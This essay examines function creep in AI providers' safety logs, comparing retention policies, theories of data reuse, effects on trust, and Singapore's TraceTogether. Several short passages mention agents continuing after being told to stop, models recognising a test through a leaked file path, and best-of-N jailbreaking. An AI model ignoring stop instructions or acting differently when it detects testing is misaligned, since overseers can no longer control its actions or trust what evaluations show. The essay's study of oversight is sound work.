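# Function creep in AI oversight logs and its effect on trust in monitoring

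## What AI oversight logs contain and what counts as function creep

Companies that offer AI systems keep records of what people type into them and what the systems do in response, partly for safety. Staff and software can search these records for people who use a model for fraud or hacking, and for models that act against their instructions. An oversight log is a record of prompts, outputs, reasoning, tool calls or metadata kept for this kind of checking. Safety telemetry is the software and people that collect, score and store these logs, together with the rules on who can access them.

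Police officers, opposing lawyers, employers and product teams may also have uses for oversight logs, which record in detail what people asked an AI system. A secondary use is any use of a record for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Function creep is a narrower term for a gradual, hard-to-notice change in what a data system is used for, large enough that people could reasonably contest it. Whether oversight logs undergo function creep, and whether that makes people less willing to accept monitoring, depends first on what the logs contain and who holds them.

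### The records that one agent session leaves

For example, an accounts clerk might work at a wholesale firm that has built an agent on a model from OpenAI. An agent is a model that uses tools and works in a loop until it finishes a task. OpenAI is the provider, and the firm is the deployer because it uses an AI system in its own work. The firm's software sends requests to the model through OpenAI's API, an interface for programs.

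The clerk asks why the firm paid a supplier twice in October. The model writes out some reasoning and concludes that it needs the invoices. It calls a tool that searches the firm's bookkeeping service, which a separate software company runs, and gets eleven invoices back. Two look alike, so the model calls a second tool that runs a short program on OpenAI's servers to compare them. It then answers that one of the clerk's colleagues entered the same invoice twice.

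*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that the use of an AI system generates, and its categories fit this session well. The inputs are the clerk's question and the firm's standing instructions to the agent. The outputs include the answer, the written reasoning and both tool calls, with their search terms and code. Environment interactions are what the tools returned, in this case the invoices and the result of the comparison. Metadata covers times, the amount of text processed and error codes. The log now also contains the mistake of a colleague who never used the agent.

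No single party holds all of this. OpenAI describes two stores for API traffic. Abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that score content for signs of misuse. "Application state" is what a feature must save to work, such as a stored response that the next request builds on. OpenAI's terms do not govern data sent to outside tool servers, so the bookkeeping company's own policy determines what it keeps. The firm may also keep its own full transcript.

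On some products, the deployer's copy is kept the longest. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a six-year default for transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines in Claude Code, a programming agent, or Cowork, a similar agent for office work. Employers access these transcripts through a compliance interface and can set a different retention period. Sessions under a zero-retention agreement do not appear in the interface.

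Software does most of the checking. Dubois and colleagues call any automated method for finding patterns in logs a scanner. Some scanners match strings of text, and others ask a language model to judge a transcript, either while the agent runs or afterwards. Simple scanners miss a lot. In one example, the team searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out how often agents had refused to carry out steps of a cybersecurity test. The search found a few refusals, but manual reading found other clear ones that were worded differently. The guide recommends combining model-based scanners with human validation, so any good monitoring system will probably need people to read some transcripts.

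A classifier would most likely find nothing in the clerk's session, and no one at the provider would read it. If a session is flagged, the rules for human review differ between companies. For Anthropic's most capable models, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lets only a small set of approved reviewers read conversations, and only through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's and other companies' models, lets authorised employees assess flagged prompts, but customers that have negotiated a master agreement are exempt from human review by default.

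### Why providers keep them

The main argument for keeping logs, rather than checking each request and discarding it, is that some misuse can't be seen in a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The attack is plain only when the prompts are viewed together, because each one alone looks like an oddly worded question. Espionage and extortion campaigns spread over many requests pose the same problem.

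Logs are also used to check the models themselves for misbehavior. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop, a failure that shows only in the sequence of steps. People can also use logs to investigate faults that nobody suspected at the time. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Researchers learned only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test.

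Providers also keep some data for legal reasons. They must report apparent child sexual abuse images, and OpenAI keeps images that its scans flag as such for manual review, even when it has otherwise promised the customer not to keep any data.

All of these reasons support keeping records for some time, but they do not establish how long. The companies' figures suggest that the retention period does not depend on purpose alone.

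### Retention periods in late 2026

The terms for individual users are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which Google updated in March 2026. The terms for businesses are in the API documentation already mentioned, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring*. *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API, and its figure may be older than the others.

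| Service | Usual period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Saved chats: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal obligations |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Abuse-monitoring logs: up to 30 days for most features | Longer if law requires it, or to protect the service or third parties from harm |
| Claude for individuals (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days. Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Safety scores: up to 7 years |
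| Claude API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Flagged content: up to 2 years |
| Gemini apps (Google) | 18 months by default. 72 hours for temporary chats or with activity saving off | Chats that human reviewers have seen: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days | None given |
| Google Cloud (Google Cloud) | Up to 30 days for the most capable models | Flagged prompts to most other Google models: up to 90 days |

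Google keeps prompts for much the same purpose, finding breaches of a usage policy, for up to 30, 55 or 90 days depending on the product and the model. Anthropic's pages for businesses are not quite consistent either. One gives deletion within 30 days as the standard, while according to the other, Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for the most capable models.

The exceptions matter more than the standard retention periods. Anthropic can keep a Claude conversation for two years instead of 30 days if an automated system flags it, even when the customer is a business with a zero-retention agreement. It can keep the score that marks the conversation as a violation for five years longer than the text, and may then no longer have the text needed to check the score. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, reserves the right to keep data about banned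 content or accounts for longer and states no limit. A court can also suspend deletion, as OpenAI had to explain to its users when it was under such an order in its dispute with The New York Times.

"Zero retention" agreements therefore still let Anthropic keep some data. Anthropic stores no inputs or outputs except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. These agreements have also become harder to get for the strongest models. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on every platform. Business customers objected, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that the company was backing away from the requirement. That title overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list that includes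 models from November 2026, still has 30 days as the default. Eligible customers of the Fable models are exempt until a system is available that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

These published terms are all promises by the providers. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis compared the policies and settings of five chatbots in February 2026. He notes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that such a comparison cannot audit what providers do inside their systems.

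### Where chat history doubles as an oversight log

Ordinary chat history lets a user come back to a conversation, while an oversight log lets somebody else check it. Providers mostly keep the two apart for business customers. OpenAI stores application state separately from abuse-monitoring records, and Google's *Data logging and sharing* separates the logs that developers own from those Google holds solely for abuse monitoring. The separation can be less clear in the part of OpenAI's API that stores whole conversations, where both kinds of record last until the customer deletes them.

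In consumer products, the same stored data commonly serves both purposes. Anthropic's 30-day rule did not change its consumer plans, because the company already retained inputs and outputs there. OpenAI's European policy lists the same user content for answering questions, for research and model training, and for monitoring misuse. Christakis found that all five providers train on consumer chats by default, and recommends that they separate safety, analytics and training in their controls and disclosures.

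In consumer products, the copy a company keeps of a temporary chat comes closest to a log kept only for oversight. OpenAI leaves these chats out of the user's history and does not train on them while they remain temporary, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". Google's copy also has a product use. It keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, partly to protect users and the public and partly so that the model can respond in context.

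This limits what any one incident can prove. A saved ChatGPT conversation obtained by a lawyer is chat history, which would exist even without safety monitoring, but OpenAI keeps a copy of a temporary chat only because of monitoring.

### Koops's definition

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but Koops found no earlier paper about the concept itself.

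In the definition of function creep, a system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do. The reference entry *Function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which people can use to crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. Google Cloud states the proper activity of its abuse logs explicitly, saying that it may log flagged prompts solely to examine whether a customer has broken its policies. Because the definition concerns the activity of a system, an employee who opens a neighbour's chats out of curiosity has misused a log but has not changed what the system does.

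*Transformative* means that the change is one of kind. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced by The Living Library, a qualitative change separates function creep from innovation. A provider that runs a more accurate fraud classifier over its logs has improved the system. If the clerk's employer began to rank staff by the errors in agent transcripts, the system would have a different function.

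The change is called creep because it happens imperceptibly. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, but Koops argues that a change that seems linear turns out not to be. The employer might first search the transcripts for leaks of customer data, then for careless handling of data, then for carelessness in general, without anyone announcing a staff appraisal system.

The word *therewith* means that the change is contestable because it altered the system's character without anyone having had a chance to argue about it. Koops treats "function creep" as a pejorative that people can use in a debate to expose the change in kind and call for the discussion that never took place. A contestable change is not necessarily wrong, and the discussion might end with everyone accepting the new use.

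Awkwardly, the definition may exclude a drastic change that is openly announced. If a provider told every user that it would sell its safety logs, it would be acting wrongly, but the change would hardly count as function creep. Much then depends on what counts as perceptible. A new clause in a privacy policy is public, but Christakis observes in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that most users will never read the fine print.

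### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, the researcher Arif Kornweitz thinks that this approach starts from a mistake. Kornweitz criticises Koops by name for what the essay calls the standard view, that a system has a clear function, that its designers control it, and that departures from the function are exceptions. Kornweitz argues that companies build algorithmic systems to be repurposed and that the capacity for new uses is one of their core features. In Kornweitz's view, creep is the "modus operandi" of such systems, and calling it an aberration suggests a degree of control that nobody has.

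The essay's main case involves no change in a system. The World Food Programme, the United Nations food agency, enters biometric data about aid recipients into a database. It announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data. Kornweitz does not report that anyone came to harm, but the case shows that people may respond to a use of data that is merely possible. This matters for a study of trust, and Koops's definition does not cover it.

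Kornweitz also describes a beneficial repurposing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested an algorithm that scored patients' health risks for racial bias, a purpose outside its original function. They found that it used the cost of care to estimate need. Because less money is spent on Black patients, the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. A rule against all secondary use would have prevented this discovery.

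The objection about exceptions seems to fail, at least against Koops's definition, which does not mention how often function creep happens. It could happen to every system and still be a contestable change each time. Kornweitz's objection to "proper activity" is more serious. If someone has to decide what a system is for, the decision will reflect that person's interests, and with AI logs that person usually works for the provider. Google Cloud's use of "solely" gives critics a fixed purpose against which to measure drift. OpenAI's European policy covers service, research, personalisation, security and the protection of third parties from the start, so very little can count as a departure from it. Under Koops's test, function creep is therefore hardest to show at companies that promise the least.

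### Three questions for judging cases

Neither author offers a test that one could apply to a news story about a chatbot. Three questions do most of the work.

The first question is whether someone kept the record for safety. If it was chat history that the user had chosen to save, the case is evidence about chatbot privacy but reveals little about oversight logs. Most consumer products use the same store for both purposes, so their records are kept only partly for safety.

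The second question is whether the new use falls outside that purpose. Data-protection law has its own tests of compatibility, but the question can be asked without them. Anthropic's treatment of flagged chats is a hard case. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use them to get better at detecting violations, including by training models for its Trust and Safety team. A later version, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas captured, allows their use for model improvement even if the user has opted out of training, where the aim is to detect harmful content, enforce policies or "advance AI safety research". Training a misuse detector on past misuse is plainly within the purpose. Safety research is a much wider field, and reasonable people could disagree about how much of it should use flagged chats.

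The last question is whether users were told the terms before they spoke. Users who know the terms can withhold information, and changing the terms afterwards takes that choice away. Anthropic announced its 30-day rule with a start date, so customers could decide which model to use for sensitive work. But notice to users doesn't reach everyone who appears in a log. Nobody told the clerk's colleague, who never spoke to the agent and appears in the log only through an invoice.

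The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given. A bookkeeper may properly tell another bookkeeper about an entry error, and perhaps a reviewer who is looking for fraud. Recording the error in a personnel file or an advertising profile would break the norms of bookkeeping, even if a policy had disclosed that this could happen.

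Monitoring is legitimate in the normative sense if it is justified, all things considered, and in the empirical sense if the people being monitored believe it is justified. Users might assume the worst, as the Red Crescent workers did, even if a provider deletes its logs on schedule and lets only a few reviewers see them. A provider could also reuse its logs freely and keep its users' confidence for as long as they didn't find out.

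## Theories of why safety records gain new uses and how that affects trust

In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) argue that a system takes on a new use only when somebody wants that use and can bring the data, the technology and the law into line with it. They disagree with critics of surveillance, who often write as if function creep happened by itself. People who worry about function creep usually point to cheap data, crises, expansions that nobody reverses, new parties and vague purposes. Any of these could make a new use easier to arrange, but none makes it certain, and each explanation leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

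### Cheap data

Records that were expensive to gather cost little to reuse. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who calls function creep "all but irresistible" because the tools companies use to spot fraud or customers about to leave also work for tracking terrorists. Koops links function creep to "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have.

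A Danish database of patient records gained new uses once its data became easier to collect. In a pilot in the late 1990s, general practitioners had to spend a whole day every three months producing very simple statistics on one group of patients, so the developers automated the extraction. Wadmann and Hoeyer (2018), in *Dangers of the digital fit*, interviewed 15 people involved and found that automation also let new organisations use the data for new purposes without the doctors fully realising it. In 2014 the Danish press reported that doctors had for years sent in details such as patients' sexual and money problems without their consent. Denmark abolished the database the same year.

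If convenience explains why records gain new uses, people should reuse the convenient ones and leave the difficult ones alone. The explanation would be weaker if records that anyone could search sat unused for years, or if people continued a use after it became harder. There is some evidence of the latter. According to *Ditching DNA on Demand* (2023), restrictions on the FBI's national DNA database led to the expansion of state and local databases with far fewer rules. The police wanted DNA matches enough to get them elsewhere. If AI providers deleted their logs sooner, investigators might likewise turn to the copies that deployers keep.

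### Crises and expansions that stay

After an attack, people ask what the authorities or a company already knew, and pressure to use existing records grows. Legal scholars have long debated this pattern. In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue against two theories. The first, the panic theory, is that frightened people support excessive measures. The second, the ratchet theory, is that every emergency adds to the government's powers and the government never gives all of the new powers back.

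Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, examined three laws that followed the 2001 attacks in the United States and the 2005 attacks in London, and found that the executive got substantially less than it requested each time. For instance, the Bush administration wanted to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without judicial review, but Congress allowed seven days, with review. This is some evidence against the theory that panic gives governments a free hand, though three laws are a small sample and all of them extended the executive's powers. Vermeule accepts that crises bring new powers, and denies only that they systematically bring too many.

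The crisis explanation would look weak for AI logs if new uses appeared as often in quiet periods as after incidents, or if a company's internal plans showed that it had decided on a new use before the incident it later gave as the reason.

A power adopted in a panic could lapse a year later, so the ratchet is a separate claim. Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has explained why powers would rise but not fall. In *It all happened so slowly*, a study of forensic DNA databases, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) offer a possible mechanism. As Bøge and Lauritsen summarise it, the "moral terrain" shifts once a surveillance technology is in place, so a use that would have shocked people beforehand seems a small step.

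The historical evidence is mixed. Congress put an expiry date on many of the most disputed parts of the Patriot Act, the American law of October 2001 that widened police surveillance, but later made most of them permanent. The United Kingdom, however, cut back its police DNA records, which a strict ratchet theory can't explain. *Was this an ending?*, by Skinner and Wienroth, describes how the government destroyed about 7.75 million DNA samples and deleted 1.77 million profiles from the police database in 2012 and 2013. Destroying the samples also ruled out any later use that needed more than the short numerical profile.

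Both cases fit a weaker version of the theory, in which expansions last unless somebody works to undo them. This version would be wrong about AI logs if companies dropped new uses about as often as they added them. Anthropic's partial retreat from its 30-day retention rule is a small reversal, though it concerned how long logs are kept rather than how people may use them.

### New parties and broad purposes

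Record systems may also gain new uses because more organisations join them, each with its own aims. Aaen and Agger Nielsen (2018), in *The Dark Side of Successful Data Intensive Projects*, call this "stakeholder creep". They followed a Danish health-data project, evidently the same patient database, from 2003 to 2015 and concluded that a surge of new parties and features caused it to fail.

Records can gain new uses without any new party becoming involved, as Bøge and Lauritsen show with a case from the Danish police. In 2000 the police started a DNA database for a short list of serious crimes, such as homicide and sexual assault, and were not allowed to register burglars. Officers on the island of Bornholm noticed that burglars left cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind, and a new laboratory technique could extract DNA from the saliva on them. The law let the police store unidentified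 traces from any crime scene, so the officers stored the burglars' traces. When they charged someone with burglary, they compared that person's DNA with the database without registering it. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered everything else in the database, and in 2005 parliament agreed to let the police register burglars too.

The Bornholm case is also a problem for the last explanation, that vague wording lets purposes grow. Data-protection law tries to prevent this through purpose limitation, which bars organisations from processing personal data in ways incompatible with the purposes they stated when collecting it. Kornweitz points out that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override this principle. If wording matters, systems with narrow purposes should gain fewer new uses than systems with broad ones. The Danish list of crimes was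 narrow, but it did not help because it restricted which people the police could register and not which traces. One case can't settle the matter. A proper comparison would have to count new uses rather than broken promises, because a company that promises very little can add new uses while breaking few promises.

These explanations overlap, which makes them hard to test separately. The Bornholm police had cheap data, a gap in the rules and what they regarded as an epidemic of burglaries. Bøge and Lauritsen's second case shows how a new use can stall when conditions are less favourable. European governments agreed to link their police DNA databases by August 2011, but five years after the deadline the network was only partly working. Several governments struggled to find majorities for the changes to national law, the software was incompatible, the profiles differed between countries, and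 some countries had no database at all.

### Which features of AI logs matter

AI logs are probably much easier to adapt to new uses than conventional databases. A database has fields that somebody chose for a purpose, and a new purpose often needs new fields, whereas a chat log is ordinary text about whatever the user raised. A deployer that already uses a language model to check transcripts for signs of fraud can have it look for signs of laziness, or of plans to join a union, by rewriting a sentence or two of its instructions. The new use then takes almost no extra work or money, at least for a first search.

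The content is also unusually intimate. People tell general-purpose chatbots about their mental health, and *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) argues for that reason that companies should by default store chat logs only briefly or not at all. This intimacy also makes the logs more sought after, since the police, an opposing lawyer or an advertiser would learn more from them than from a list of purchases.

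Agents add records of what people and software did. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that audit logs capture who approved an agent's security-critical actions, when, with what parameters and with what outcome. It also quotes the European rule that providers of high-risk AI systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These requirements are sensible for investigating an accident, but they also produce a dated list of each employee's decisions, which a manager could use for appraisals. Such record-keeping can change the work it documents, which some researchers call accountability capture.

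The enormous volume of logs works against reuse. A scanner that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations produces a thousand false alarms per million, and somebody may have to read each one. Searching everyone's chats therefore takes a lot of work. The volume doesn't protect a person whose name the police already have, because pulling up a single account is easy.

Liability could either limit or expand how a company uses its logs. A company that searches them for threats may find one and then be blamed for what it did or failed to do, which gives it a reason to search less and delete sooner. But if it has a legal duty to report, its safest course might be to report anything doubtful. Concern for reputation seems to limit new uses more dependably where customers have bargaining power. A single consumer who objects can only leave, but Anthropic changed course after business customers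 objected to its retention rule.

### The argument that reuse damages acceptance

If a company tells users that it keeps logs to stop fraud, hacking and violence, and later lets employers or advertisers search them, critics can argue that users accepted only the first purpose. This argument is weak as an account of actual consent, because most users never read the terms. It works better as a claim about what people could reasonably expect when they typed, which Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity supports.

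A better argument, which does not depend on consent, is that each new use needs its own justification. Monitoring everybody's conversations is a serious intrusion, justified by the gravity of the harm it may prevent and the small number of people who see the results. Neither justification applies to staff appraisal, where the harm is minor and the readers have power over the person who wrote the text. A company can't justify a new use by saying that it already has the data, just as a landlord who may enter a flat to fix a leak may not read the tenant's letters while inside.

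These arguments about legitimacy are normative. The empirical claim about trust is that people who learn of an unwelcome use also stop trusting the original one, because they can't see inside the company to check which team reads what. The Danish database is an example. The doctors who built it valued its original purpose, which was to help practices see how well they treated chronic illness, but that use was lost along with the others when the scandal broke. Wadmann and Hoeyer think the system's smoothness contributed to its collapse, because new uses could grow without anyone negotiating over them, so disagreements surfaced all at once. They also found that stated ambitions for the data had profound effects even where it was hard to tell whether anyone had acted on them.

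It is less clear how far distrust spreads. Some Danish citizens and health workers said publicly that they no longer trusted the state with health data, but surveys still showed relatively high trust in state institutions. The loss of trust may have been limited to the record system, but a similar loss would still be a problem for a company whose safety monitoring depends on such a system.

### Whether fair procedures make people cooperate

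Research on policing bears on why people accept being watched. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and 804 of them again a year later. Belief that the authorities were legitimate was a better predictor of whether people said they obeyed the law than their expectation of being caught. That belief depended more on whether they thought the police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler calls this fair treatment procedural justice. It usually includes a chance to give one's side, neutral application of the rules, respectful treatment and some reason to believe that the authority means well.

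On this theory, trust depends largely on how a company reuses its logs. Secret reuse meets almost none of the theory's criteria, because users get no say and no explanation. A referral rule that the company publishes in advance, applies evenly and opens to appeal might earn considerable trust, even from people who dislike it.

Field experiments have given less consistent results than the surveys. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013), had officers in Queensland follow a script based on Tyler's ingredients at 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland for *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy during Road Traffic Encounters* (2015), and drivers' trust in the officers fell relative to a comparison group.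 Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and accepted that perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but found that nobody had shown that fairer treatment makes people more likely to obey the law.

Applying research on policing to AI logs adds further doubt. Drivers meet an officer, whereas most users never learn that a scanner has read their conversation. Cooperation also means something different for AI users, mainly staying on a monitored service and speaking openly. And Tyler's findings describe ordinary residents, so we can't infer from them whether someone planning an attack, the person who matters most for safety monitoring, cares about fair procedures.

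### The argument that refusing reuse damages acceptance

One view is that companies endanger the legitimacy of monitoring when they keep logs but don't act on them. If a company reads everyone's conversations, sees a credible plan to kill people and tells nobody, it has intruded on all its users without protecting any of the victims. People who learn of this may reasonably conclude that safety was a pretext. On this view, reporting the plan to the police fulfils the purpose of monitoring and shouldn't count as function creep.

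Confidentiality is central to psychotherapy, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested similar protection for conversations with AI. But therapists' confidentiality has limits. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports that the lab's co-director, law professor Ryan Calo, said chatbot confidentiality also does not necessarily hold when harm is pending.

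OpenAI banned the suspect in the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack but did not alert the police. In March 2026, weeks after the shooting, a poll asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should make AI companies report users in such situations. According to Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), 45% wanted mandatory reporting of illegal activity and another 32% wanted it even for potentially illegal activity. Panic could explain these results. Posner and Vermeule, replying to a critic of their earlier article, suggest that such shifts can also be rational, because people learn from an attack that the benefits of security are larger than they had thought and adjust their views.

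However, people can support reporting without trusting the companies that do it. In a subscriber survey by The Logic (2026), a Canadian news outlet, 77% of respondents backed mandatory reporting of suspected imminent violence, and nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. People can want a company to call the police about others and still become more guarded themselves. We can't infer from either result how the respondents would behave.

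The argument also assumes that the company recognised the warning, but warnings look clearer after the event. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, observes that assessments of suicide and self-harm risk do little to predict what people will do, and there is no obvious reason to expect better predictions of violence. The Walrus' *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* (2026) notes that the police already knew the Tumbler Ridge attacker well. It also takes seriously the worry that a duty to report would make companies pass on ambiguous remarks to protect themselves. A mistaken report sends the police to someone who did nothing wrong, and that person's friends will probably hear about it.

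The arguments for and against reuse conflict less than they appear to, because reuse is hardest to justify for sale and staff appraisal, which have nothing to do with preventing harm, and easiest to justify for a narrow class of threats. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes roughly this division. Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after human review, and would decide for themselves how to handle content that is worrying but not clearly illegal. The cases in between are harder to judge. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies contextual integrity to the referral policies of major American AI companies and includes alternative readings of those policies that could change its judgments.

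### What happens to detection when users leave

Even a justified new use of safety logs could make monitoring less effective if it drives dangerous users away. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 users of a service are planning serious harm and its monitor catches 60% of them, or 600. The company then announces a new use for its logs, and 30% of the dangerous users move to services that nobody monitors. The monitor catches 60% of the 700 who remain, or 420. To catch 600 again, it would have to catch about 86% of them.

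In general, if the monitor catches a share *d* of dangerous users and a share *m* of them leaves, the detection rate has to rise to *d* / (1 − *m*) to make up the loss. With *d* at 60%, the requirement climbs quickly:

| Share of dangerous users who leave | Caught at 60% detection | Detection needed to catch 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 540 | 67% |
| 20% | 480 | 75% |
| 30% | 420 | 86% |
| 40% | 360 | 100% |

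If more than 40% leave, no improvement in the monitor can make up for it.

The calculation assumes that those who leave are as easy to catch as those who stay. Careful users are probably the most likely to leave, and the monitor might have missed many of them anyway. It would still catch 600 if all 300 who left were among the 400 it would have missed, but only 300 if they were all among the 600 it would have caught.

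It also treats every catch as equally useful, though some types of reuse can change how many attacks each catch prevents. Suppose that closing an account stops one in five of the people caught, so that 600 catches prevent 120 attacks. If referral to the police stops three in ten, 420 catches prevent 126, slightly more despite the departures. The new use breaks even if it makes each catch about 43% more effective. Referral might conceivably do that, but selling the logs or using them to appraise staff would drive people away without making any catch more effective.

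Nobody has published measurements of these quantities for a real AI service. The number of dangerous users is unknown, and so is the share that monitors catch, because a company can't count the ones it misses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on even simpler totals: the number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 2025, and how many of these the AI system handled badly. The share of dangerous users who would leave is harder still to measure, because researchers would have to find people on services that keep no records, and then separate those who left because of a new use from those who object to any monitoring. How much harm a ban or a referral prevents is also unknown.

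Therapy may offer the closest comparison. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn potential victims, and estimated that the requirement raised homicides by 5%. Dangerous patients may have avoided treatment or told their therapists less, though his data covered only homicides, not what patients said in therapy. Chatbot users can avoid a reporting rule by switching services in a few minutes, which is easier than finding another therapist.

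## Case histories of earlier record systems that did or did not drift

Singapore, Germany, Denmark, the European Union and the United States have all used records in ways that many of the people in them had not expected. Unlike chatbot users, most people in these cases could not leave, or could do so only by giving something up. Participation figures are therefore a poor guide to how much trust they lost.

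### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones running the app, and later small tokens for people without smartphones, exchanged encrypted signals over Bluetooth and kept them for 25 days. The system did not record anyone's location. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site.

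Nobody had to decide to add the new use, criminal investigation, because the Criminal Procedure Code already let the police order anyone to produce data and TraceTogether was not exempt. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan told parliament that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) said that the police had requested the data once, over a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app.

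The public learned on 4 January 2021, through a question from a member of parliament, that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Answering for the government, Desmond Tan said in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used* (2021) that the police could obtain any data for this purpose.

Participation then rose. Balakrishnan put it at 78% the day after Tan's answer. In about a month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined. By the end of April, about 92% of people over the age of six were taking part and 1,155 had asked to withdraw, as Balakrishnan reported in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021). He inferred from the early figures that Singaporeans still trusted the system and the police. But the government had announced in October 2020 that people would need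 TraceTogether to enter public venues, so even people who distrusted it had a strong reason to sign up.

Public opinion got worse, as far as anyone measured it. For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (2022), Huang, Tay and colleagues interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. They scored the words people used about their concerns as positive or negative, and the average score was lowest in January 2021. In answers about data security from January and February 2021, 64 of the 388 phrases the team coded mentioned the Criminal Procedure Code. Yet by mid-February, 93 of 99 older respondents and 100 of 116 younger ones were using TraceTogether. The team interviewed different people each month, so it could not track changes in individuals' opinions. Scores had also become more negative after the October announcement,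 so some of the unhappiness was probably about compulsion rather than the police.

People could also stay registered but cooperate less. TODAY's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) described users who limited their use of the app or token after the news. Anyone who kept the app but switched off Bluetooth still counted as a participant. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore*, which covers a later stage of the pandemic, found that nearly every resident had registered a device but that compliance with uploading the data was only moderate, possibly for reasons unrelated to police access.

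*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys of the same 674 users, one early in the programme and one after it was fully running, and interviews with 12 users. People who trusted the government more at the start had fewer privacy concerns later. Worries about secondary use were most closely linked to how open people thought the government was about what it did. This fits Tyler's theory that people care about how an authority treats them, but it does not show how much the disclosure itself reduced trust.

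The government admitted its error within days. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) promised a law that would restrict police use of contact tracing data to seven categories of serious offence. Parliament passed the law in February. Only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request, and an official who used the data for a lesser offence would commit a crime. The law left one gap, because the ministry thought it would not be feasible to keep the data separate if a court tried a serious and a lesser offence together.

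In the same debate, several members of parliament asked the government to let the police use the data for more offences, such as molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. The ministry agreed that the data would help solve these crimes but refused to loosen the new limit, which had not yet become law.

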